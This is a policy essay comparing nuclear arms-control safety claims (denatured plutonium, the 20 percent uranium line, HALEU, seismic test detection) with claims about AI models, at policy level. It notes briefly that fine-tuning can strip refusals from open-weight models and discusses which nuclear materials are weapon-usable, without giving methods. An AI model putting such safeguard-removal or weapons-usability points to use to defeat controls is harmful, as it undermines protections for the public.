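# How technical safety claims behind arms control and dual-use rules have held up, and what that means for AI agreements

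## What a technical safety claim is and when it counts as wrong

A control regime is a set of rules, in a treaty, law or licence, that limits who may have or do something dangerous. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its nuclear inspections, is part of one such regime, and export laws that restrict which machines and software a company may sell abroad are another. Many regimes depend at some point on a technical safety claim, which is a claim that an object cannot be misused, or that someone will notice the misuse, because of how the object is built or the laws of nature.

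Since 1946, experts have told governments that plutonium mixed with the wrong isotope would be of little use in a bomb, that a seal on a container would show whether anyone had opened it, and that a cipher was weak enough to export. They have also warned that some kinds of cheating could not be detected. Some of these claims held up and some did not. Two newer claims are that an AI model no longer has dangerous knowledge its developers tried to remove, and that a publicly released model will keep its safeguards when other people modify it.

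*Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, a guide to arguing that software is dependable, defines a claim as a statement about a property or behaviour that someone can check for truth. "This technology is safe" does not qualify until the speaker names the misuse it is supposed to be safe against. Ideally, the speaker also states the tools and time available to the person attempting that misuse.

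### How a rule comes to rest on a claim

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the US State Department published in March 1946 as a plan for the international control of atomic energy, clearly shows this pattern. It rejected international ownership of the whole field, on the expectation that a total monopoly would cause resentment and lose political support. Instead, it divided dangerous activities from safe ones on technical grounds. The dangerous activities were mining uranium, enriching it and running reactors that make plutonium, and only an international agency would control them. Nations and private firms could do work that was "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", whatever the operator intended and with very little supervision. Radioactive tracers for medicine were the clearest case of safe work, while the report called large power reactors running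 on specially treated fuel "more marginal".

The claim draws a line between safe and dangerous activities, and the rule is then looser on the safe side, with fewer inspectors, easier licences or wider ownership. A regime that supervised everything equally would not need the claim. A mistake in it can be serious because supervision is weakest where people relied on the physics. The 1946 plan addressed part of this problem, warning that the line would "not stay fixed" and that a control agency unable to keep re-examining it would not deserve confidence.

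A rule in force today works in much the same way. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track nuclear material in countries under its safeguards. *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*, by Fattah and Khlebnikov, quotes in full the paragraph of the model agreement that sets out when they may stop. Tracking ends when the material has been used up, has been diluted until it is useless for any relevant nuclear purpose, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses nearly the same words in its regulation *Termination from IAEA safeguards*. Once the agency accepts that some waste meets the test, the country removes it from the inventory. If the country has only the basic agreement, nobody has to report on that waste or inspect it again.

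*Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, by Hogue, Moran and colleagues, describes how hard it is to define "practicably irrecoverable" in a way that is objective and that inspectors can verify. Experts convened by the IAEA in 2016 recommended that, for plutonium and enriched uranium, recovery from waste should take ten times the effort of producing similar material from ore. Euratom, the European nuclear authority, keeps waste under safeguards as long as it is at least as rich as uranium ore, which Euratom sets at 1,000 grams of uranium per tonne, with equivalent figures for plutonium and enriched uranium. Hogue and colleagues built a formula around relative effort, but they concede that its effort scores come from expert judgement and are somewhat subjective. These working definitions compare the waste with something else, although the legal phrase reads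 like a fact about the waste itself. If recovery became much easier, a claim that waste is practicably irrecoverable could become wrong even though the waste had not changed.

Safety engineers record such conditions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, where the scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. The paper's sketch of a safety case for an AI system includes an expiry condition. It allows for one year of expected improvement in the techniques people use to get more out of the model, plus a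 set amount of extra training, after which the developer must write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a case that serves only to justify a decision already made. They also object that developers of advanced AI tend to argue that a finished system is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engineers rely on careful decisions throughout design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of their argument. This matters for any rule that adopts a safety case's conclusion, because readers of the rule may not see the conclusion's scope or the kind of evidence behind it.

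### What experts wrote, what the rule assumed, what the public heard

A claim can change as it passes from one group of people to the next, so a verdict has to say which version failed. The 1946 plan, for example, made some use of denaturing, which means mixing a nuclear material with another isotope of the same element to make it unfit for weapons. Twelve days after the plan was published, the State Department released a statement by twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, two of whom had helped to prepare the plan. They wrote that secrecy had kept the technical facts from the public and that "some public misunderstanding" had followed about how much safety denaturing could give. The plan had never claimed that controls based on denaturing alone would be adequate. A critic who quotes a newspaper from that spring may therefore be refuting a claim the experts never made.

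The opposite can also happen, when experts themselves drop the doubts before a decision. *Trouble in the trough* (Pearce, 2020) follows one number through the British government's scientific advice at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Modellers in London estimated that each infected person would infect 2.7 others, but that 3.9 was also credible, and Pearce reads their results as allowing cases to double in as little as three days. On 16 March 2020, the minutes of the government's scientific advisory group gave a doubling time of five to six days, and the chief scientific adviser told the public that it was about five. A week later, the minutes put it at three to four days. Over fifteen days, cases grow eightfold if they double every five days and thirty-twofold if they double every three.

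Pearce's explanation borrows from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), MacKenzie proposed that the people who produce knowledge about a technology see a good deal of uncertainty in it, those who only use that knowledge see much less, and outsiders or supporters of a rival technology see the most. The trough is the dip in perceived uncertainty among users. Officials who write rules are usually users. In the Covid case, some of the same people produced the models and then turned them into advice, and Pearce argues that they saw less uncertainty when they were giving advice.

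The evidence for this is only suggestive. Pearce had to reconstruct the modellers' early views from a later journal article, because their reports to the government were still unpublished. Pearce also cites Myanna Lahsen's study of climate modellers, which found that the people who build models can be the most prone to trusting them too much. Either way, the caveats in a technical paper are poor evidence of what the people drafting the rule believed.

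### Scoring a claim

Four questions apply to every case:

1. Was the claim false when its makers made it, did later technique overtake it, or was it true only under narrower conditions than the rule assumed?
2. Was the error a false reassurance or a false alarm?
3. How long did the claim stand after people began to rely on it?
4. Who exposed the error?

False reassurance is the belief that a safeguard protects more than it does. A false alarm is the belief that a danger is greater or harder to control than it is.

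A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a laboratory certifies that a padlock will resist opening for one hour. A town then lets quarry owners store explosives without a night watchman if they fit this padlock and a patrol passes every hour. Nine years later, an independent locksmith opens one in ten minutes in front of the town council. If tools on sale when the laboratory issued the certificate could have done the same, the claim was false when made. If the locksmith needed a tool invented last year, later technique overtook the claim. A third possibility is that the certificate covered only hand tools, the town left that limit out of its rule, and the locksmith used a power tool. The laboratory's claim was then correct, but the explosives are still poorly protected.

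Each version is a false reassurance that lasted nine years, until independent adversarial testing exposed it. In such testing, people other than the makers try to make a safeguard fail. For an example of a false alarm, suppose instead that the town believes no padlock can hold for more than five minutes, and bans private storage. The quarries pay for years to have explosives trucked in, until a trial shows that ordinary padlocks hold for an hour.

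Real cases are harder to judge, especially when a technique existed in secret long before anyone published it. Claims that hold only under narrow conditions are also easy to misread when they come with a proof. In the late 1990s the US government ran a competition for a new standard cipher, and the designers of one entry, DFC, offered "provable" security. According to the competition's *Status Report on the First Round*, the proof covered some forms of attack under a particular mathematical model. Other researchers then applied attacks the model did not cover to ciphers of the same family and to reduced versions of DFC. The proof remained correct, but DFC's designers conceded that provable security was "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

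A claim that nobody has refuted scores only as "held so far". *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that one break-in shows a system is insecure, but no number of years without one shows it is secure, since a break-in may not have happened yet. Herley concludes that a single failure can refute the claim that a safeguard is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that it is necessary, because that would take a system that lacks the safeguard and is known to be secure. For example, Herley used a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this does not disprove the advice that such passwords are unsafe.

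False reassurance is easier to disprove than false alarm. Someone can disprove the claim that a safeguard is secure by defeating it. The claim that a safeguard is necessary is harder to disprove, because a year without incident while it is in place is consistent with the safeguard being either necessary or unnecessary. Herley's argument does not apply to every false alarm, however. "Nobody could detect a violation of this kind" is a claim about what people can do, so a convincing demonstration of detection can disprove it.

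Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases in health and environmental policy that critics had described as needless regulation. It counted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had imposed a measure and later science gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases met both conditions: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and the evidence on roughly another third was still unsettled.

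Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their count of four false alarms does not establish that they are rare. It is better read as a minimum, because a strict test for harmlessness leaves many cases unsettled, perhaps permanently. Requiring evidence of harmlessness is still worth copying, because a lack of reported accidents is weak evidence that a fear was excessive. But they count a false alarm only if a regulator acted on it, which is too narrow for arms control, where an exaggerated fear of cheating can do harm by preventing an agreement. Any count of false reassurances also has a weakness, because failures are more likely to be published than uneventful successes.

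Like the padlock story, the case histories below give published outcomes, such as how many devices failed and how quickly. They leave out how anyone defeated a safeguard or would make a weapon.

### The AI terms

The AI model behind a chatbot is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly, using examples, until the model performs well. The model's knowledge and safeguards are spread across the weights, with no single entry for a fact about chemistry or an instruction to refuse a request. This makes it hard to show that a particular piece of knowledge or a safeguard has been removed.

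The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. "Open source" is a stricter label that also covers such things as the code and the training data. Open-weight models made up more than half of commercially available models in the spring of 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*.

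Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small amount of new data. Developers use it to make a model more helpful or to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also use it to remove those refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments and developers handle open release, adds that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repair a safeguard that fails. After an open release, the original safeguard has to withstand every technique people invent later, much as nuclear waste has to stay irrecoverable after inspections end.

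Scholars disagree about how much nuclear history can teach us about AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies play a large part in developing it, and that it changes fast. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, for instance as a warning about what will not carry over. This reply is persuasive on how officials handle expert claims, since they have to do that for both plutonium and AI. It is less persuasive on timing, because how long a claim about a metal or a seal held up is a poor guide to how long a claim about an AI model will last.

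## Denatured plutonium and the 20 percent line for uranium

Denaturing was the part of the 1946 plan that would have let nations and private companies run large nuclear power stations. It depends on isotopes, which are versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons. Isotopes of the same element can behave very differently in a chain reaction, but their chemistry is nearly identical, so purifying plutonium chemically leaves its mix of isotopes unchanged. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that fuels most reactors and uranium bombs. Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, takes large specialised plants.

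Plutonium comes almost entirely from reactors. Uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and soon becomes plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon makers want. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of this plutonium absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Some plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons, which can start a bomb's chain reaction too early. This effect, called preinitiation, can greatly weaken the explosion. Adding plutonium-240 was therefore an obvious way to spoil plutonium for weapons, and chemical processing could not remove it. Ordinary power stations produce a good deal of plutonium-240 because their operators save money by leaving fuel in the reactor for a long time. The resulting plutonium, called reactor-grade, contains more of it than weapon makers prefer.

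### What the planners claimed in 1946

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was the main author of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. He and the other consultants wrote that both uranium-235 and plutonium could be denatured with "no essential loss" of usefulness as reactor fuel. They said that no method then known could make effective atomic explosives from the denatured material without first removing the denaturant. They thought it "dubious" that anyone could develop a cleverer method that left the denaturant in, and said that doing so would certainly take a very large scientific effort.

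The consultants based a sliding scale of controls on this. They would count an installation as safe if it held only a small amount of denatured material and did not produce much new bomb material. An installation with a large amount of denatured material, or a small amount of material that was not denatured, might still be safe with some supervision. The international agency would own any installation that made or used large amounts of material without denaturing it.

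Power stations of up to a million kilowatts, about the size of a large modern reactor, could then be classed as safe. They would burn denatured fuel and contain no extra uranium or thorium for breeding more fuel. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from such a station would require about one kilowatt from the agency's own reactors, which had to make the fuel. National and private operators might therefore be able to produce about half of all atomic power. If an operator diverted the fuel from a single station, it might be "some two or three years" before the material could be used in a small number of weapons.

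They hedged this claim, writing that developments which were not "in principle impossible" might make denatured material usable. This was one reason they expected the line to move. They also thought there would be time for more study, because the agency had to build up a stock of denatured fuel before anyone could run the stations.

The twelve scientists who tried to clear up the public confusion on 9 April 1946 were more cautious. In a statement released by the Department of State (1946), they explained that removing a denaturant would take a plant of the same general type as the enormous wartime works at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plant already existed, it would take some months. Without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed, they wrote, "it would be unwise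 to rely on denaturing" for even a year's delay. The warning time therefore depended on whether inspectors could rule out a hidden plant, as well as on the isotopes.

The scientists also conceded that denaturing would in some cases "not completely preclude making atomic weapons", although it would make them much less effective. The consultants had allowed for this by using the word "effective", but a reader could easily miss it and conclude that a bomb made from denatured material was impossible. Secrecy prevented the scientists from saying which cases they meant, but later evidence suggests they meant plutonium.

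The claim was basically sound for uranium. Uranium mixed with enough uranium-238 cannot explode in any quantity, and the fuel in most of today's power stations contains enough. Plutonium-240 has no comparable effect on plutonium in any amount that a power reactor produces. The 1946 texts used the word "denatured" for both metals, so the good case for uranium made the weak case for plutonium seem stronger.

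No government ever had to rely on the plan. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from Los Alamos, President Truman's envoy Bernard Baruch added sanctions that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union immediately rejected the revised version. The United Nations commission debating the plan dissolved in 1949.

The plan also depended on uranium being scarce. The international agency was to own the world's uranium mines, and in 1946 experts thought good ore was rare enough for this to work. They knew of only a few rich sources, such as the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. By the 1950s, Summerscales recounts, uranium had turned out to be more abundant, and control of the mines was no longer workable. This was partly why the IAEA, founded in 1957, received the narrower job of regulation and oversight. The belief in scarcity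 was false from the start, and it lasted about a decade at most. The twelve scientists had also stated that nobody could foreseeably release atomic energy without uranium as a raw material. That claim has held so far, but it is much less useful for control when uranium is common.

### The test of 1962

In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear device in Nevada to find out whether reactor-grade plutonium would work in one, and it did. According to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, Britain supplied the plutonium under a 1958 defence agreement, and the yield was less than 20 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The government kept the result secret until July 1977 and released further details in 1994. It still withholds the exact yield, the quantity of plutonium and its mix of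 isotopes, arguing that this information would help countries seeking a bomb.

The weapon laboratories had already rejected the concept of denatured plutonium by the time of the first release. Robert Selden, an American weapon designer, called it "fallacious" in 1976. A 1997 Energy Department assessment, quoted by Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) in *Science*, concluded that a state or group with technology no better than that of the first nuclear weapons could get a reliable yield of one or a few kilotons from reactor-grade plutonium, and probably a good deal more. One kiloton is far less than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but about 100 times that of the largest conventional bombs.

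If the 1997 assessment is right, the consultants' claim about plutonium was probably false when they made it in March 1946, because they already knew the technology of the first nuclear weapons. One could argue in their defence that a kiloton was not an "effective" explosion by wartime standards, or that they imagined a stronger dose of denaturant than power reactors produce. The twelve scientists' prediction of weaker weapons is consistent with the assessment, which describes a guaranteed yield well below that of the wartime bombs. The public belief in denatured plutonium was a false reassurance. It lasted 16 years until people inside the US weapons programme refuted it with the test, and another 15 until the public could learn of the test. For most of that time, outsiders had no means of checking the claim.

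### Was the plutonium really reactor-grade?

The 1994 release did not settle the matter, partly because the definitions had changed. In 1962, American officials called any plutonium with more than about 7 percent plutonium-240 "reactor-grade." In the 1970s they introduced a middle category, "fuel-grade," for 7 to 19 percent, and kept "reactor-grade" for anything above that. The Energy Department did not say which definition it used for the test.

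*What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used* (Jones 2013) collects the arguments that followed. In 1996, Alexander DeVolpi suggested that the government had been deceptive and cited a British contact who believed the material was fuel-grade. John Carlson and colleagues at Australia's safeguards office first placed it near the weapon-grade end of the fuel-grade range, but by 2006 the office had raised its estimate to between 14 and 18 percent Pu-240. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the IAEA, gave 12 percent in 2002, citing an unnamed source. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, has used a figure that implies 13 or 14 percent.

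Jones argues that the plutonium used in the test contained 20 to 23 percent plutonium-240, which would make it reactor-grade even by today's definition. In October 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American weapons programme, asked its Hanford plutonium plant for a batch with 20 percent plutonium-240. The fuel kept rupturing, and Hanford gave up after nearly two years, having reached only 15 percent. Britain was testing fuel for its new power stations by leaving it in reactors for unusually long periods, and by mid-1962 some of this fuel could have supplied plutonium with the higher plutonium-240 content. J. Carson Mark, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1993 that the test used plutonium with the highest plutonium-240 content available.

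This is circumstantial, but it explains more than the lower figures do, because the United States had no obvious reason to import plutonium at 12 or 14 percent when it had already made some at 15. However, Mark was speaking three decades after the event, and Britain may not have handed over its most extreme material. The test plutonium was probably above the modern threshold, though only the US and British governments can confirm this.

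Even a figure of 23 percent would fall short of the plutonium in spent fuel from current power reactors, which has the equivalent of more than 30 percent. Jones accepts that nobody has tested such material in a weapon, but replies that testing every mixture is unnecessary. The Department of Energy based its conclusion on the 1962 result, its whole record of nuclear tests and its ability to predict new ones. This is a reasonable way to reach a conclusion in physics, but outsiders have to take it on trust. The department also had a policy aim, since it said openly that it released the details to raise awareness of the risks of separating plutonium from commercial fuel. Still, it had access to the best evidence, and the British government has backed its conclusion.

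The industry's better argument is that reactor-grade plutonium is impractical for weapons. Some supporters of this argument calculate the chance that a weapon would go off too early, and others calculate the effect of the plutonium's heat. They can also point out that the United States has never chosen it for its own arsenal. The Department of Energy concedes part of this, describing reactor-grade plutonium as significantly more radioactive, which complicates the design, manufacture and storage of weapons. Using it would require expensive remote-handling plants to protect workers, and would raise concerns about the exposure of military personnel.

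Critics reply that these are reasons for a government to choose weapon-grade plutonium if it can, but one that has separated a large stock of civil plutonium and wants a bomb quickly may not have the choice. No weapons of this type are known, but Jones notes that no country is known to have used neptunium in a weapon either, and nobody doubts that it would work. The critics have the stronger argument, at least for setting rules, because inspectors have to worry about any material a determined state could use, including material that would be a poor choice for a superpower's arsenal.

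The IAEA follows the critics' view. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reproduces the table on which the agency bases its inspections. The table classes plutonium as "direct use" material, which could go into a weapon without further enrichment or conversion in a reactor, and applies the same threshold to weapon-grade and reactor-grade plutonium. The only exception is plutonium containing 80 percent or more plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off intense heat and powers some spacecraft. The plutonium-240 in a country's power-station plutonium therefore does not exempt it from any inspections or seals.

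### How 20 percent became the line for uranium

For uranium, unlike plutonium, a rule did come to depend on dilution. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a program to share nuclear technology with other countries for civil use. The United States prepared to export small research reactors, and the National Security Council specified that their fuel should not be of "weapons quality". The term had no official definition, so Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, had to propose one.

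Hafstad's 1954 Atomic Energy Commission memorandum, *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, starts from an estimate that uranium with less than about 5 percent uranium-235 could not explode in any quantity. Los Alamos had advised that 10 percent material was unsuitable for any practical weapon, but that "no definite upper limit can be set". Hafstad therefore proposed to treat uranium up to 10 percent as safe in any amount, and uranium between 10 and 20 percent as safe only if each country's total stayed below a ceiling. The ceiling was meant to leave each country without enough material for a single one-kiloton weapon. Hafstad thought that even a country at the ceiling would need "the utmost ingenuity" to make one.

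The 20 percent figure came largely from reactor engineering. American research reactors used fuel with 93 percent uranium-235. In a preliminary analysis, Hafstad estimated that a reactor redesigned for 20 percent fuel would need only 20 or 25 percent more uranium-235, at little extra cost. With 10 percent fuel, it might need two or three times as much. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, conclude that the 20 percent limit was a compromise between reactor performance and the risk of weapons, and that the ceiling on quantity was there to balance that risk.

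Hafstad's summary at the front of the memorandum describes uranium enriched to 20 percent or less as "not of weapons quality" and leaves out the ceiling. The formal recommendations two pages later include it, but an official who read only the summary would have learned the simpler rule that later took hold.

It took hold for practical reasons too. Hafstad had assumed that most foreign customers would want very small reactors, and that most of the fuel could be enriched to 10 percent or less if necessary. As Brown and Glaser show, many customers wanted the full 20 percent, and American companies sold several larger reactors, any one of which could strain the ceiling. Countries with ambitious programmes, such as West Germany and Japan, would soon have exceeded it. In 1958 the United States abandoned the enrichment limit as well and began to export weapon-grade uranium. According to *NNSA to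 ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a note from IPFM, an international group of experts on nuclear materials, the two superpowers sent reactors with such fuel to about forty countries without nuclear weapons in order to win allies.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, led the United States to revive the 20 percent limit for new exports. In 1978 it began a programme to replace the richer fuel already abroad, but nobody revived the ceiling. By 1980 an international study led by the IAEA was describing 20 percent as "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use, a much stronger claim than Hafstad had made. The IAEA's definitions put all uranium below 20 percent in the "indirect use" group, meaning material that nobody could make into a weapon without enriching it further or converting it in a reactor.

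American security rules also drew a line at 20 percent. Kemp and colleagues report that the Atomic Energy Commission organised a new study in the mid-1960s and then exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to below 20 percent from its domestic security rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over civil regulation, adopted the same line in its 1979 rule on physical protection. The reasons are unclear because the details are still classified. At the time, only research reactors used much uranium of this kind, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once.

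Kemp and colleagues suggest another reason, rooted in the mistaken belief that uranium was scarce. The panel of industry representatives that shaped the commission's approach expected future reactors to run on plutonium. Some moderately enriched uranium might have looked like a minor risk compared with widespread plutonium fuel. Uranium proved plentiful and cheap, and the plutonium economy never developed, but the exemption remained in place.

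People inside the government occasionally had doubts about the 20 percent line. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel* (2025) reported on a nearly fifty-year-old document in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had commented on a State Department cable about such uranium and IAEA safeguards. In 1984 J. Carson Mark, who had run the division that designed the country's nuclear weapons, told a congressional hearing that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent could be used in weapons, but the 20 percent line did not change.

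Hafstad's claim that uranium enriched to 10 percent is safe in any amount, and uranium enriched to 20 percent is safe in small amounts, has held so far. The rules included the 20 percent figure but not the limit to small amounts, and that version of the claim failed. For several decades the omission made little practical difference because few facilities held much uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, although no rule required this.

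### Reactors designed to sit just under the line

That is now changing. Many new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 10 and 20 percent uranium-235, while conventional power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 percent. Some very small reactors lose so many neutrons that they could not start without HALEU. Energy Central's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* explains that in other reactors it gives more power and longer fuel life, which improves the economics. Most designers favour 19.75 percent, to get as close to the 20 percent line as they comfortably can.

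Kemp and colleagues, including the veteran weapon physicist Richard Garwin, argued in June 2024 that this makes the forgotten condition matter again. The US government was funding more than ten reactor concepts, and in many of them a single reactor might hold enough HALEU for a weapon. Using published data and an unclassified formula from the wartime bomb project, they estimated that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon. At 19.75 percent, they calculated, the yield could match or exceed that of the Hiroshima bomb. They acknowledged that the weapon would be challenging to design. One challenge is preinitiation, but it is a much smaller problem for HALEU than for reactor-grade plutonium, and they took the 1962 test as evidence that designers could overcome it.

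They asked for a new study by the weapon laboratories. Because the Energy Department was paying to develop HALEU, they also wanted an independent body to review the result. In the meantime, they favoured limiting the enrichment of power-reactor fuel to 10 or 12 percent, or guarding large stocks of HALEU as strictly as bomb material. Current American and international standards never place HALEU in the top security category, which requires operators to prevent theft. The second category aims at detecting a theft early.

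The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in September that it was unconvinced. It argued that research reactors had run on HALEU for over sixty years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it, and that IAEA inspections worked. It also argued that turning HALEU into a bomb would be very complex, and perhaps impossible for some types of reactor fuel. The society objected strongly to the article's claim that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb", and to a recommended limit that seemed to prejudge the study. It warned the United States against changing an international standard by itself.

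The society's criticism is partly fair. The article claimed "days away" without analyzing how long the work would take, and it was odd to ask for a study and recommend its likely answer in the same article. But the sixty-year record of research reactors is weak evidence about power stations with far larger stocks. Research reactors mostly held small amounts, and for about two decades many of the exported ones ran on weapon-grade fuel instead. The society also described the current definitions as the product of careful international work on the risks at every level of enrichment. On Brown and Glaser's account, the 20 percent line began as one American official's compromise, and the safeguard that went with it disappeared.

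Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, objected mainly that Kemp and colleagues had almost ignored what a lower limit would cost, though they also found the weapons argument unconvincing in several respects. Cosgrove and Read wanted regulators to look for the best balance between the risk and the benefits. Hafstad did something like this in 1954, for reactors that needed much less fuel. Kemp and colleagues do address costs briefly, saying they expect that many designs could go ahead under a 10 to 12 percent threshold with only modest economic consequences.

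The two sides disagree less about the physics than the tone of their letters suggests. Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* article, notes in a later paper, *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025), that public reports from the US national laboratories describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as "impractical but not impossible". Industry can stress "impractical", while critics can stress "not impossible". Neither side has published evidence that settles how impractical it is, and the people who could say more work with classified data.

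Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), responded on 2 January 2025 in a letter to *Science* that the NNSA (2025) also published. The NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear warheads and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Hruby wrote that the agency had regularly evaluated the risks of HALEU, though its reports were largely classified, and that it was "finalizing plans" to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Hruby left office that month with the change of administration, but IPFM reported at the time that the study was still likely to go ahead.

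Nearly two years later, there is no public sign of a committee, a report or a cancellation. The National Academies have held public webinars on the future of nuclear energy, including one on *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, but these cannot replace an assessment that draws on classified work.

The fuel programme has moved faster. In July, World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reported a third round of government HALEU allocations, for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and a small reactor for the US Air Force. The main difficulty now is supply. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), an August report by Congress's auditors, found that HALEU supply may not meet near-term demand.

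Moving the line would also make inspections more expensive. Moore explains that the IAEA sets the frequency of its visits by how much material of each type could go missing between them. Halving the threshold for plutonium, for instance, would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is already short of money. Reclassifying HALEU would also require more inspections, and member states would have to agree to pay for them. Every reactor that a company designs around 19.75 percent fuel gives its government another reason to leave the line where it is.

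## Whether underground nuclear tests could be detected

Governments have also tried to restrain nuclear weapons by agreeing not to test them. A test ban depends on the claim that if one country breaks it, the others will notice. In the talks that began in 1958, American officials came to doubt this claim far more than later evidence justified. This was their main error, and it was the opposite of the public's earlier mistake of trusting denatured plutonium too much.

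Fallout from nuclear tests made the talks urgent. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Experts from both blocs agreed fairly easily that they could detect explosions in the air and the sea. Explosions deep underground were harder to detect because their radioactive debris may never reach the surface, leaving the shaking of the ground as the only signal.

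### How seismologists recognise an explosion

A seismometer records the motion of the ground, including noise from wind, ocean waves and traffic. Earthquakes and explosions send out several kinds of wave. P waves are the fastest, and travel through rock much as sound travels through air. S waves are slower and shake the rock sideways. Surface waves spread across the ground. If enough stations time the arrival of the P waves, seismologists can work out where the event happened and roughly how deep it was.

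*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found that analysts could classify over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes because they were too deep or in an implausible place for a nuclear test. The deepest nuclear explosions had been about 2.5 kilometres down, and hardly anyone had drilled deeper than 10 kilometres, so any event clearly below 15 kilometres had to be an earthquake.

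For shallow events, seismologists compare the strength of the P waves with that of the surface waves. An explosion pushes outward about equally in all directions, which produces strong P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more sideways motion and much larger surface waves. Magnitude measures the size of each wave, and one unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, give the example of an underground explosion in the Aleutian Islands with a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9. An earthquake with equally strong P waves would have had a surface-wave magnitude of about 6.1.

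Small events are harder to classify. Their surface waves can disappear in the noise, and mines and quarries set off many chemical explosions that resemble small nuclear ones.

Some treaties limit the size of tests, so analysts also need to estimate the yield. They use a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude of the P waves, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. The slope b is around 0.8, so a tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.8 to the magnitude. The constant a depends on how well the rock around the device takes up the energy and how well the deeper rock transmits it. Constants from one test site can therefore give badly wrong yields at another.

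### The Geneva experts of 1958

In April 1958 an American government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, together with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The panel had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada the year before.

When experts from East and West met in Geneva that July, they still had data from only that one explosion. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismic stations, and ten ships to detect tests in the air and the sea. He expected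 this network to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, which the Soviet experts estimated at about 20 a year and the Americans at about 100.

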